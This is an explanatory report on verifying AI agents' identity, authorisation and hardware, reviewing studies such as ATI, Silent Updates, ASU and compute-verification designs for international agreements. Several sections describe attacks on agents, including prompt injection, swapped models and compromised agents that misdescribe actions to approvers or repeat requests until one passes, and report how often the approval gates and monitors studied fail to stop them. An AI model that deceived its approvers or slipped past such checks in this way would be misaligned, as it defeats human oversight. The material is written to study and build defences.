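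However, the procedure proves only that the signer controls the key. As with any signature, a thief may have copied the key, and the message may be false. The procedure also cannot detect a change of model, because the signature still verifies if somebody replaces the model and keeps the same key and certificate.

### The five planes of Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, try to close the last of these gaps for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation runs a certificate authority for its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners, so the organisations don't need a shared authority above them. Each authority may certify only its own organisation's agents, so an attacker who took control of the supplier's authority could impersonate the supplier's agents but not the bank's.

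A checkpoint outside the model examines each request in five layers, which the paper calls planes. The table lists one attack per plane and the share of trials in which the attack failed before and after the researchers switched that plane on.

| Plane | What it does | Example of an attack | Stopped before | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checks that the sender signed the request with its own key | Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
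| Trust | Checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate for its own organisation, and that it has not expired or been revoked | Certificate from an unrecognised authority | 56% | 100% |
| Attestation | Compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions | Swapped model | 0% | 100% |
| Policy | Applies fixed rules to every database read and write | One organisation telling another to change its records | 16% | 71% |
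| Accountability | Keeps a signed log and flags suspicious patterns | Combining private data from two offices | Flags only | Flags only |

The swapped model is the most informative case. The replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did its assigned job, so its behaviour didn't reveal the swap, and it passed the identity and trust checks in every trial. Only a direct comparison with the approved model detected the swap.

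The policy plane did less well because a rule works only on the action it describes. For example, the rule against processing a transaction twice relies on the transaction's number, which some models left out. Authorisation, which determines what an agent may do, needs more than the three rules in this plane.

Nguyen and Husain ran 14 attacks in a simulation of university offices, using five models, five wordings of each attack and three repetitions. A panel of five language models judged the results. The share of attacks that failed rose from 43 per cent with no defences to 84 per cent with the four blocking planes on. For three attacks, the researchers ran only the deciding comparisons and inferred the remaining values from how the checks work. Among the 11 attacks they ran in full, the share that failed rose from 40 to 80 per cent.

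These averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Seven of the 14 were attacks that one plane fully covers, and all seven ended at 100 per cent. Prompt injection, which no plane addresses, stayed at about 52 per cent. Including more injections would have lowered the total for the same defences. The undefended figures are weak evidence about frontier systems, since the agents ran on small or old models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Two of the five models stopped no injections, while another stopped 93 per cent.

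The planes had little effect on harmless tasks, which succeeded 92 per cent of the time with them on and 91 per cent without them. The checks took only about 174 microseconds per request. Attestation, excluding the check on the system prompt, accounted for just 0.2 microseconds of that because the simulation only compared names and recorded values. Measuring the actual files of a large model would take far longer.

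Nguyen and Husain also tested something different from what they designed. Their design lets the receiving organisation check what the caller is running, which they present as the new feature. The caller's authority records the approved model, tools and a fingerprint of the system prompt in the agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what is running now, and the receiver compares the two. The software they released works this way, but their results come from a separate testbed. In that testbed, the checkpoint examined the agent that received the request rather than the caller, and it did so inside the same process and without a signed report. The 100 per cent result therefore shows that a comparison catches a changed model when the measurement is accurate.

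In the released software, the caller's host computer produces the report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify it. For the company in the example, the report would be useful if an intruder had altered the agent's prompt but left the host alone. It would be much less useful if the supplier wanted to hide a switch to a cheaper model, because the report would then be the supplier's own claim. Hardware that verifies which program is running could strengthen the report, but the prototype does not include it. The design also does not detect stolen keys. Somebody has to notice the theft and revoke the certificate, and the researchers did not measure how quickly a revocation would reach every partner.

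### Whether the tested model is the one being served

Most suppliers rent a frontier model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model on the provider's computers. A supplier reporting on its agent can therefore only repeat the model name that the provider returns.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much an outsider can learn from that name. It defines a "silent update" as a change that materially affects a system's behaviour and that the provider does not publicly link to a named version and date. The change may be to the model itself, the system prompt, a safety filter, or the routing that determines which model answers.

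Two researchers scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One researcher answered 29 questions about each company from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, using archived pages where the current ones had changed. The other then audited the evidence. They also tried to trace each company's latest safety evaluation to the model on sale. The trace succeeded only if the document named a unique version, customers could still call that version, and the methods were detailed enough for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

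The study could not fully match published safety results to a fixed model version for any of the nine developers. All nine put a date or version in their model names, and seven publish numerical safety results. Five document names that let customers select a fixed version, but only Anthropic uses such a name to identify the version it evaluated, and the study gives it partial credit. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, yet some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

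A model's name does not always identify a specific version. The safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not specify which of these produced the results. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

Even a precise name would not prove which system is acting, because the provider supplies it. No company offers a public way to confirm that the model, prompt and filters behind an answer are the ones that were evaluated. The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

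None of this is evidence that a provider has swapped a model. Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, and a company may keep careful records that it doesn't publish. The overall ranking deserves some caution because it relied on a single scorer. The zero for tracing is more reliable because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples and recorded the near misses.

### Rules for disclosing changes

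Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change should create duties for the provider:

- A large shift in capability or in what the model refuses, or the appearance of a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in the system's answers to a large set of test prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, would require a logged disclosure within a fixed period.

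Outsiders could help enforce the first two by testing the system, but contracts may stop them. Six of the nine companies either forbid benchmarking, as Cohere does, or forbid competitive uses in terms broad enough to cover it. The paper therefore also recommends legal protection for people who run such tests in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research.

The paper's numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and somebody would have to decide which changes in behaviour matter. A provider could also keep its system's answers steady on the test prompts while they drift on others. Changing the prompts or keeping some of them secret would make this harder. The rule on components relies on the provider to report changes that nobody outside can see. Tests of a closed system can show that its behaviour has changed, but not whether the model or something around it caused the change.

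Replicate, a company that hosts models, already names each version by a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that fixed identifiers are practical. They also argue that an evaluator who records the fingerprint can later verify that the served version is identical, which overstates a little what the fingerprint can show. It prevents anyone from quietly attaching the same name to different contents, but a customer who receives only answers must still trust Replicate to run the version it names.

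### The June 2026 shutdown

The identity of the user became an urgent problem for Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

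Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this was because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after general users had been without it for about 19 days.

A user's internet address or billing country would not have shown their nationality, since both indicate a place and many foreign nationals live in the United States. Nationality is also hard to check when people don't log in to Anthropic's own products. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that requests also arrive through API calls, tools built into other companies' software and autonomous agents. In those cases Anthropic can recognise the customer's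 key, but the person whose nationality matters may be the customer's employee or contractor. Anthropic would need the customer to check its own users and would have to rely on the customer's answer.

Because there was no way to verify users' nationality, the shutdown complied with the order by blocking everyone, including users the order did not cover. A nationality check would have kept the models available to Americans. But it would not have addressed what Anthropic believed was the concern behind the order, a reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, because an American who knew the method could also have used it.

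### Proving nationality without handing over a passport

A provider that checks nationality has to collect sensitive information. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* also includes employers and professional credentials in this information, and argues that what a provider may collect, and how people can challenge a refusal, are legal and social questions as well as technical ones. If the provider keeps these details with people's requests, it also holds a record of what named individuals asked a model, which a thief or a government might want. Nguyen and Husain warn that the certificates and logs used in checks between agents can expose which organisations deal with each other, and that their own design lacks the privacy controls that university student records would need.

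The usual reply is that a credential can prove one attribute without revealing the rest. A passport office could combine each attribute with a different random number, compute a cryptographic hash of each combination and sign the set of hashes. To prove citizenship, the holder reveals only that attribute and its random number. The provider recomputes the hash and checks the office's signature without learning the holder's name or date of birth. The random numbers prevent the provider from working out the hidden attributes by hashing likely values. A zero-knowledge proof can reveal even less. For example, it can show that a person is over 18 without revealing their date of birth.

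This answers much of the objection, though less of it when nationality is itself the sensitive fact. Someone who shows the same signed credential twice can also be recognised, unless the system issues single-use credentials or hides the signature inside a zero-knowledge proof. Privacy also makes misuse harder to catch, because a provider that knows less about the holder is less likely to notice that a citizen has lent the credential to somebody else. Such credentials would have kept Fable 5 running on the evening of 12 June only if users had already held them and Anthropic and the companies that resell its models could already check them.

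## Authorisation: what was permitted, and whether that is what happens

Suppose the company knows which agent wants to pay the altered invoice and on whose behalf. A finance manager has told the agent to pay invoices of up to €10,000 from existing suppliers, and this invoice is for €8,000. The agent is therefore authorised to pay it, although the new bank account on it belongs to a thief.

### Permission and precondition

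The manager can grant, narrow or withdraw permission for the payment. A precondition of the payment is that the account belongs to the supplier, and the manager cannot make that true by deciding it. The company can look up the permission in its own files, but it needs outside evidence that the account is the supplier's.

How the manager words the permission affects which question the new account raises. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, separates information that helps an agent choose within its permission from information that would widen it. In the survey's example, an agent may send a report to a partner's contact and can use a trusted directory to find out that the contact is Alice. If a document it reads contains a request to copy in Bob, the agent needs new permission, however relevant the document is to the task.

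Under the rule "pay existing suppliers", the agent chooses the account number, and it will probably take the number from the invoice. Under the rule "pay existing suppliers into the accounts on file", a new number needs approval from whoever keeps the file. The narrower rule is safer because that person can ring the supplier to check the number. But if they simply copy it from a fraudulent invoice, the agent will pay the thief without exceeding its permissions.

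### Delegation

The agent may hand part of its work to another agent, for example one that handles foreign payments. In a sound chain of delegation, no link passes on more authority than it holds. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write the condition as

scope(*k*) ⊆ scope(*k* − 1)

where scope(*k*) is everything the *k*-th agent in the chain may do. The manager might control €50,000, give the agent €10,000 of that, and let the agent give its helper €2,000 for one supplier only. Some credentials enforce the condition cryptographically: a holder can add restrictions before passing the credential on but cannot remove any.

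This is not enough when several agents share a limit. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item bought. The user's agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one item. Both keep to their limits, but the user ends up with two items. A retry can also cause a duplicate purchase, because a purchase that seemed to time out may have gone through. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves a purchase before making it. The limit is checked and the reservation made in a single step, so two agents cannot both claim the last item allowed. Retries also carry the identifier of the original attempt, so the seller can recognise a repeat.

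### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a program that misused its authority without anyone breaking into it. The program was a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. It had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics about its use. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and when one named the billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it didn't distinguish its own authority from the user's. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

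An agent that reads strangers' documents can make the same mistake. The fraudster cannot access the company's money, but needs only to send a fake invoice to an agent that can. A check of the agent's permissions would not detect the fraud, because the agent is allowed to make the payment.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a thing and carries the right to use it. If users had needed to give the compiler a capability for the output file, only those who already had the right to write to the billing file could have chosen it. The company's agent could likewise hold one token per supplier account instead of general access to the bank. It would have no token for the new account on the altered invoice, so somebody would have to issue one. If the company relied on the invoice to issue that token, the payment could still go to the new account.

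### Three bindings

Facts and permissions can both go out of date after a gate has checked them. For instance, the manager might put the invoice on hold a second after the gate approves it. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The action itself can also change in that gap, if somebody replaces the account number. A short expiry time gives little protection against this, because a program can swap an account number in milliseconds.

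Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández separate three bindings that a system needs:

- identity binding, which ties the agent to a secret that only it should hold;
- authorisation-request binding, which ties the evidence of permission to one exact request and the policy it satisfies;
- runtime execution binding, which ties the authorised request to what the system then does.

A system can have the first two and still carry out something nobody authorised. To show how far cryptography can go, they built a prototype in which the agent sends a gateway a zero-knowledge proof that three conditions hold:

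1. *H*(secret, random value) = the agent's public identifier
2. SHA-256(plan) = the published fingerprint of the plan
3. *P*(private attributes, plan) = 1

*H* and SHA-256 are hash functions, which compute fingerprints. *P* is the policy, which gives 1 when the plan complies. The attributes are facts about the agent's authority, such as a spending limit. The gateway verifies that the plan complies without seeing the plan or the attributes. It also checks that the proof is recent and that nobody has already used its one-time number.

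The proof does not show that the attributes are true. None of the three conditions requires an outside authority to have signed the attributes, so an agent that knew the policy could invent attributes that satisfied it. A company using the scheme would want the finance department to sign the spending limit, and a fourth condition to check that signature.

On a desktop computer, the prototype took on average 62 milliseconds to prepare the inputs, 352 to produce the proof and 309 to check it. These times include starting the software afresh for each step, so a service that runs continuously should be faster. The proof is only 805 bytes. The proof system also needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from it could forge proofs. The policy is built into the compiled proof program, so changing a rule means recompiling the program. Nobody independent has audited it.

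The agent produces its proof before it acts, and the proof cannot constrain what happens afterwards. This problem, runtime execution binding, remains unsolved. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest adding protected hardware that reports what it is running, or signed receipts for what was done. The prototype also omits the binding to context that their formal model includes, so it could not tie the proof to a record of whether the invoice was on hold.

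### Showing the approver the real effect

One way to close the gap is to have the component that obtains the approval also carry out the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) combines this with a test. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already require the second condition. The code a payer enters must be linked to the amount and payee shown to the payer, and changing either invalidates the code.

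The design has two parts. Effect binding means that the approval is valid for one fully specified action and nothing else. Trusted rendering means that a program outside the agent's reach draws what the approver sees, using the action itself and not the agent's description of it. The researchers' gateway, ASU, would handle the invoice like this:

1. The agent sends the proposed payment to the gateway, which runs on another machine. The gateway converts it into a standard description with every recipient, amount and other detail, and computes the description's fingerprint.
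2. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the description and draws a card from it. The manager opens the card on a phone. The agent receives only a reference number.
3. If the manager approves, a private key on the phone signs the fingerprint together with the reference number and a one-time number.
4. The gateway checks the signature and carries out the stored payment once. If the agent sends different details, the gateway refuses them.

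The card lists every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible and confines the agent's explanation to a box marked as untrusted. In one test, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when shown the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all refused when shown the card.

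Existing software often lacks one part or the other. Kodathala and colleagues produced identical requests in MCP's form-based approval prompts for two different payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to another account. The payment scheme AP2 rejected every attempt to change what a user had signed, but its sample card displays a name the merchant chooses, so two payees could look the same. The researchers also examined ten frameworks for running agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms for which they could measure effect binding, three passed, one passed in part, and four let someone change the action after approval.

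### What the approval tests found

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials with simulated approvers. They also replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent to find. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Weaker form of approval | ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the action or reusing the approval after a yes | 100% | 0% |
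| Lying about the action to an approver who compares the request with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Lying to an approver who believes the agent's explanation | 54% | 54%, or 5% with the explanation removed |
| Repeating requests until one succeeds | 100% | 45–60% |

The zero in the first row follows from the design, because the gateway can execute only the description it stored. The second row depends on how approvers behave, which the researchers assumed without testing any people. For example, they assumed that an approver misses a changed name in an email address 20 per cent of the time.

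The newer study tested 15 language models from nine companies directly. They refused 30 per cent of attacks when given the agent's description and 98 per cent when given the card. The second figure is far better than the result for the language-model judges in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but the tasks were different, so that comparison is only suggestive. Within the newer study, though, the same models judged the same attacks, and better information made most of the attacks detectable.

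The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests when they saw the card. Most of those refusals happened because the test cards contained placeholder text where a real message would be. Excluding those cases, the figure is about 2 per cent. A separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted display on the agent's own computer, because no experiment tampered with that display. The phone could still help if the computer were compromised, and its signature lets an outsider check the approval later.

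Kodathala and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. The protocol guarantees that any executed action is one the person approved if the approver decides from the trusted part of the card, only the phone's owner can register its first key, and the page on the phone displays the same action that the key signs. If any of these assumptions is dropped, an attack becomes possible again. The last assumption matters because the phone's key signs a message without displaying it, so the approver has to trust the page.

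The card for the altered invoice would accurately show €8,000 going to the new account, as the invoice specifies and the agent intends. It could also show that the company has never paid this account before, but not who owns the account. The 98 per cent doesn't indicate how often an approver would catch this fraud, because the attacks in that test left a visible difference between the task and the action, which the altered invoice does not.

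### Authority from a recorded case

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, split the decision to authorise a change among several evaluators. Their agents manage cloud computers and have no standing power to change anything. When an agent proposes a change, the system writes a "justification proof", which is a structured record rather than a mathematical proof. It sets out the change, the relevant circumstances, the policies that apply, the risk, and the most that an approval could permit. He and Yu describe it as a claim until others have checked it.

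Each evaluator examines the same record and approves, rejects or abstains. The system then applies a fixed rule:

- it rejects the change if an evaluator with a veto rejects it, or if total rejections reach a set number *r*;
- otherwise it approves the change if approvals reach a set number *k*;
- in all other cases it escalates the decision.

Approval creates a temporary credential that works only for that change and typically lasts five minutes if the action is destructive. Just before acting, the system can recheck a condition, such as whether a server it is about to shut down still has traffic. This shortens the time between the check and the action, but only for conditions that someone has listed.

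The prototype has seven evaluators of five types, including two that check policy, two that check which systems depend on each other, and one that refers cases to a person. He and Yu tested it on 10,000 synthetic requests, 2,400 of them unsafe. The prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400, while a single policy check let through 336. When they relied on one evaluator, 61 of 200 cases with malformed evaluator output would have gone ahead. When they removed the temporary credential, all 300 attempts to go beyond an approved change became possible. These results show that the parts work against faults the designers chose. Escalated requests count as successes, although a person might then approve them.

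### Certificates that work across platforms

The same action, such as publishing a file, may be a typed command on one platform and a step in a hosted session on another, so a company that uses several platforms may be unable to compare its approval records. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a common "action certificate" that follows one action from start to finish through five checkpoints: a check against policy, the opening of the record, the assumptions behind the action, any approval, and the outcome. This makes it broader than the certificates of fact that a gate collects.

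The certificate also records whether an approval could have stopped the action, so an auditor can tell the difference between two records marked "approved". On some platforms the approval could have stopped it. On others, separate software controlled the action, the platform proceeded without a firm stop, or the evidence arrived only afterwards. Other fields describe where the action leads, such as whether the destination is public and whether the agent used a company or personal account.

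The system chose the expected response in all 96 cases of Wang's benchmark, while fixed rules did so in 58 per cent. The cases are 24 scenarios repeated on four kinds of platform, and every accuracy figure in the paper is a whole number of twenty-fourths, so the effective sample size is probably closer to 24. No errors in 24 independent cases would still be compatible with an error rate of about 14 per cent. Wang has not published the scenarios, so outsiders cannot judge whether the expected responses were right. Removing the fields about destinations lowered accuracy to 87.5 per cent. The platforms supplied only about 52 per cent of the expected records, because some report events after they happen.

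### What each design depends on

Zhou and Zhang argue that every part of a system can follow its own rules while a restriction gets lost between them. In their example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver anything to anyone. They state the requirement as

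effects the system allows ⊆ effects the approved policy allows

Testing this requires a description of everything each tool can do, similar to the tool models that Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts require. If a tool starts forwarding data to another company, the description becomes outdated even though the tool's name and inputs stay the same.

The survey also lists what each type of mechanism depends on, and the table applies those dependencies to the four designs. The delays come from different machines and tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

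| Design | What lets the action go ahead | Average or typical delay | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | A proof that the request meets a coded policy | About 0.7 seconds | The code matches the intended rule, and its inputs are true |
| Kodathala and colleagues | A signature on one described action | About 7 milliseconds, plus the approver's time | Every action passes through the gateway, and the description matches the real effect |
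| He and Yu | Enough approvals of one record | 58 milliseconds | The limits in the record are right, and the cloud platform enforces them |
| Wang | A policy decision, with review where required | 0.35 milliseconds | Platforms report events fully, and early enough for someone to intervene |

### An authorised action under a bad policy

Now suppose the manager's rule is bad and lets the agent pay any existing supplier's invoice up to €10,000, without review, into whatever account is printed on it. The altered invoice would then comply with the rule.

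Under the zero-knowledge scheme, the agent can produce a valid proof and the gateway will accept it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge this specification gap and say that companies must govern their policies as carefully as their keys. In their model, each request includes the exact policy version, which would help an investigator afterwards, but the prototype does not yet implement this.

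ASU would never show the manager a card, because the policy doesn't require one. Kodathala and colleagues accept that approval protects only the actions it covers. In their tests, an agent that split a large payment into small ones always succeeded when the policy didn't limit the total and never did when it set a limit. A rule requiring approval for every new recipient would bring the altered invoice to the manager's attention, but the company has to adopt it.

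He and Yu say that their framework does not produce correct policies, and that a record built on stale information may accurately preserve the wrong reasons. Their design still offers some protection, because risk evaluators can object to a change that the policy evaluators accept, but this helps only if the two groups have different information. If all seven evaluators consult the supplier file that the fraudster has altered, they will agree with each other, and He and Yu warn that such a group protects less than its size suggests. Wang's certificate has a field for who owns the destination, which is useful only if something other than the agent fills it in and the policy uses it. Wang claims only to have kept the decision, the review and the evidence together, not to have solved governance.

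### An approver who accepts everything

Even if the company has a sensible policy, its manager may tap "approve" on every card, including one that pays a thief. Effect binding would still work, because the gateway would pay the thief exactly what the card showed, and only once. The company would also have a signature showing that the manager's phone approved the payment. Kodathala and colleagues say their design does not cover a person who knowingly approves a harmful action. For inattentive approvers, they offer limits on repeated requests, but acknowledge that these only reduce the attacker's chances.

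A careless approver can do more harm when the card offers to allow similar actions in future, because a single careless tick then covers later actions too. With a simulated approver who accepted 30 per cent of requests unread, attacks that tried to stretch an earlier approval succeeded 30 per cent of the time without this option and 70 per cent with it. Asking less often might keep approvers more alert. In a simulation of fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 31 per cent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. This difference means little, because the researchers chose the fatigue settings themselves and changing those settings changes how the policies rank.

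Wang also wants to save reviewers' attention for the cases that need it, and sends 29 per cent of the benchmark to review. If the reviewer accepts everything, the certificates will still be complete and name the person responsible, which helps after a loss. The zero-knowledge scheme has no human approver. The nearest equivalent to a reviewer who accepts everything is a gateway that permits everything, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández assume that nobody has compromised the gateway.

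He and Yu's design works best here, because one evaluator who always says yes cannot authorise anything alone. A low-risk change, for example, needs three approvals from at least two types of evaluator. He and Yu do not claim that the system would work if all the evaluators failed. For the invoice, the company could add an evaluator that asks the payee's bank whether the name matches the account, and that blocks the payment if it doesn't, even if the manager has approved it.

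## Physical trust: whether the hardware and measurements can be believed

Suppose the company pays suppliers only for goods that have arrived. A scale in its warehouse weighs each pallet and signs a record, such as one stating that 400 kilograms arrived on Tuesday. The signature shows which device made the record and that it is unaltered, but not that the goods arrived. The scale may have correctly weighed a pallet of bricks, or it may have recorded the wrong weight because it was badly calibrated or someone leaned on it.

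Cryptography protects a record once it is signed. Whether the record was true when it was signed depends on the device that made it, where that device was and who had access to it. The designs for gates, identity and authorisation all rely on some device in this way, such as the phone that displays an approval card or the host computer that reports which model an agent is running.

### Remote attestation

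Remote attestation gives the job of reporting what a computer is running to a chip that the computer's ordinary software cannot overrule. If the supplier's server had such a chip, the company could check it like this:

1. The manufacturer has built a private key into the chip and issued an identity certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, each piece of software computes a fingerprint of the next piece before running it. The chip stores these fingerprints, called measurements, where later software cannot overwrite them.
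3. The company sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
4. The chip signs the number together with the measurements.
5. The company checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values, which are the fingerprints of software it has approved.

The procedure replaces trust in the supplier's word with trust in several other things.

| Step | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|
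| Key | The chip maker kept no copy, and nobody can read the key out of the chip |
| Measurement | The first code to run measures correctly, and the measurements cover everything that affects behaviour, including settings and model files |
| Challenge | The number is unpredictable, and the reply comes from the server in question |
| Signed reply | The chip signs only measurements that it holds |
| Comparison | Somebody competent has reviewed the approved software, and nobody can change it once it is running |
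| All steps | Nobody on the premises has tampered with the chip, the memory or the wiring |

A dishonest supplier could forward the challenge to a second server that runs the approved software and pass back its answer. The company would then have proof that a genuine chip somewhere is running that software, but a different machine would be handling the company's messages. Designers prevent this by having the chip also sign the key that protects the connection.

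Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated attestation schemes that companies had already put into service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives several reasons to expect more failures. Chip designers give up some security for speed, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Designers also can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Replacing four million AI chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

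Attestation is still useful to an ordinary company, because a fraudster who forges invoices by email is unlikely to have access to the supplier's server room, and the chip maker has no stake in the invoice. Attestation gives much less protection when the suspected cheat owns the machine, because the owner has unlimited time alone with the hardware.

A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties use attested hardware to share data for one purpose. Each encrypts its data so that only a program both have inspected can read it, and the program releases only its result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. In principle, the institute could run its tests on a developer's model without seeing the model or revealing the tests.

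### Six ways to check a rival's data centres

The hardest case is an agreement between rival states. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will deploy a frontier model widely until the model has passed certain safety tests. Each then has to check data centres that the other controls, and may suspect that the other has ordered its chip makers to help it cheat.

Baker and colleagues examine how states could do this for projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for months. The inspected state declares its data centres and what it used them for, and the inspecting state then has to establish four things:

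- the declared work happened as described;
- the models, data and code in that work comply with the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no large undeclared data centres exist.

A state that wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely, so the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest part. If the chances of detecting a violation were 95, 95, 90 and 30 per cent for the four items, a careful cheat would face a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

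Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, each of which could in principle cover all four items.

| Approach | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they process | The inspecting state has to trust the chips' design and manufacture |
| Network taps | Separate devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware around the chips |
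| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Small jobs can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
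| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The chips could give the most detailed record, but they are the hardest component for a rival to trust. Separate devices avoid part of this problem because engineers can design them for security alone. They can also be added to chips already in use. However, they observe the chips from outside. A power meter, for example, can show that a data centre is busier than its declared work requires, but an analyst has to infer what the extra work was.

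The approaches that rely on people need little new technology, so states could start using them soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, which gives some idea of how many people might have to keep a secret. But a state could limit a forbidden project to a few vetted staff, and it would need fewer people if AI systems did more of the research.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in checks of this kind. But much of the equipment does not exist yet, and they expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based approaches until researchers solve a long list of problems. Their analysis draws on published work and 18 expert interviews.

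### A design without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), advises against trying to build one secure chip that both states could inspect and trust. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

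The design, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, lets each state rely on its own computers. It would follow a piece of AI work from the network to a disclosed result in seven steps:

1. A network tap sits on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside. It computes fingerprints of all the traffic that passes, without interpreting any of it.
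2. The fingerprints leave over an optical fibre. A splitter divides the light so that both states receive the same signal. The inspected state recomputes the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The inspected state keeps the traffic and writes a list of what its servers were doing at each time.
4. Later, the inspecting state picks some fingerprints at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed auditing room inside the data centre.
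5. The inspected state supplies the traffic that matches those fingerprints. Inside the room, computers belonging to each state, and preferably to a third party as well, check the match and rerun the work. They also test whether it followed the rules, for example by using only approved models.
6. The computers compare their verdicts, and no result leaves the room unless they agree.
7. The result goes to both states. If nothing is wrong, it need only list the fingerprints that were challenged. If there is a violation, it can identify the suspicious ones.

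Each state can check what the other's computers send, so neither has to trust them. If the inspecting state used its tap to smuggle out secrets, the inspected state would see data that did not match its own calculation. The inspected state also retransmits every outgoing signal through its own equipment, which removes information hidden in the timing or the light. A second splitter sends a copy of the retransmitted signal back to the inspecting state's device, which can confirm that nobody changed the contents.

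Both states still have to trust a few shared parts, such as fibre splitters, one-way links and enclosures, but these contain no programmable logic. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and either state can take one to a laboratory and examine it under a microscope.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which both states might distrust. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer therefore sends the inputs to a powerful one but withholds the output that the inspected state has claimed. The small computer then compares the two outputs. A sabotaged chip without access to the claimed output can match it only by doing the calculation.

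### What random checks can detect

The auditing room would rerun only a small sample of the work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the room checks *n* records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre, so the method could be affordable even for a very large one. It also works well against an opponent who wants to cheat in secret, since a single detection exposes the cheating.

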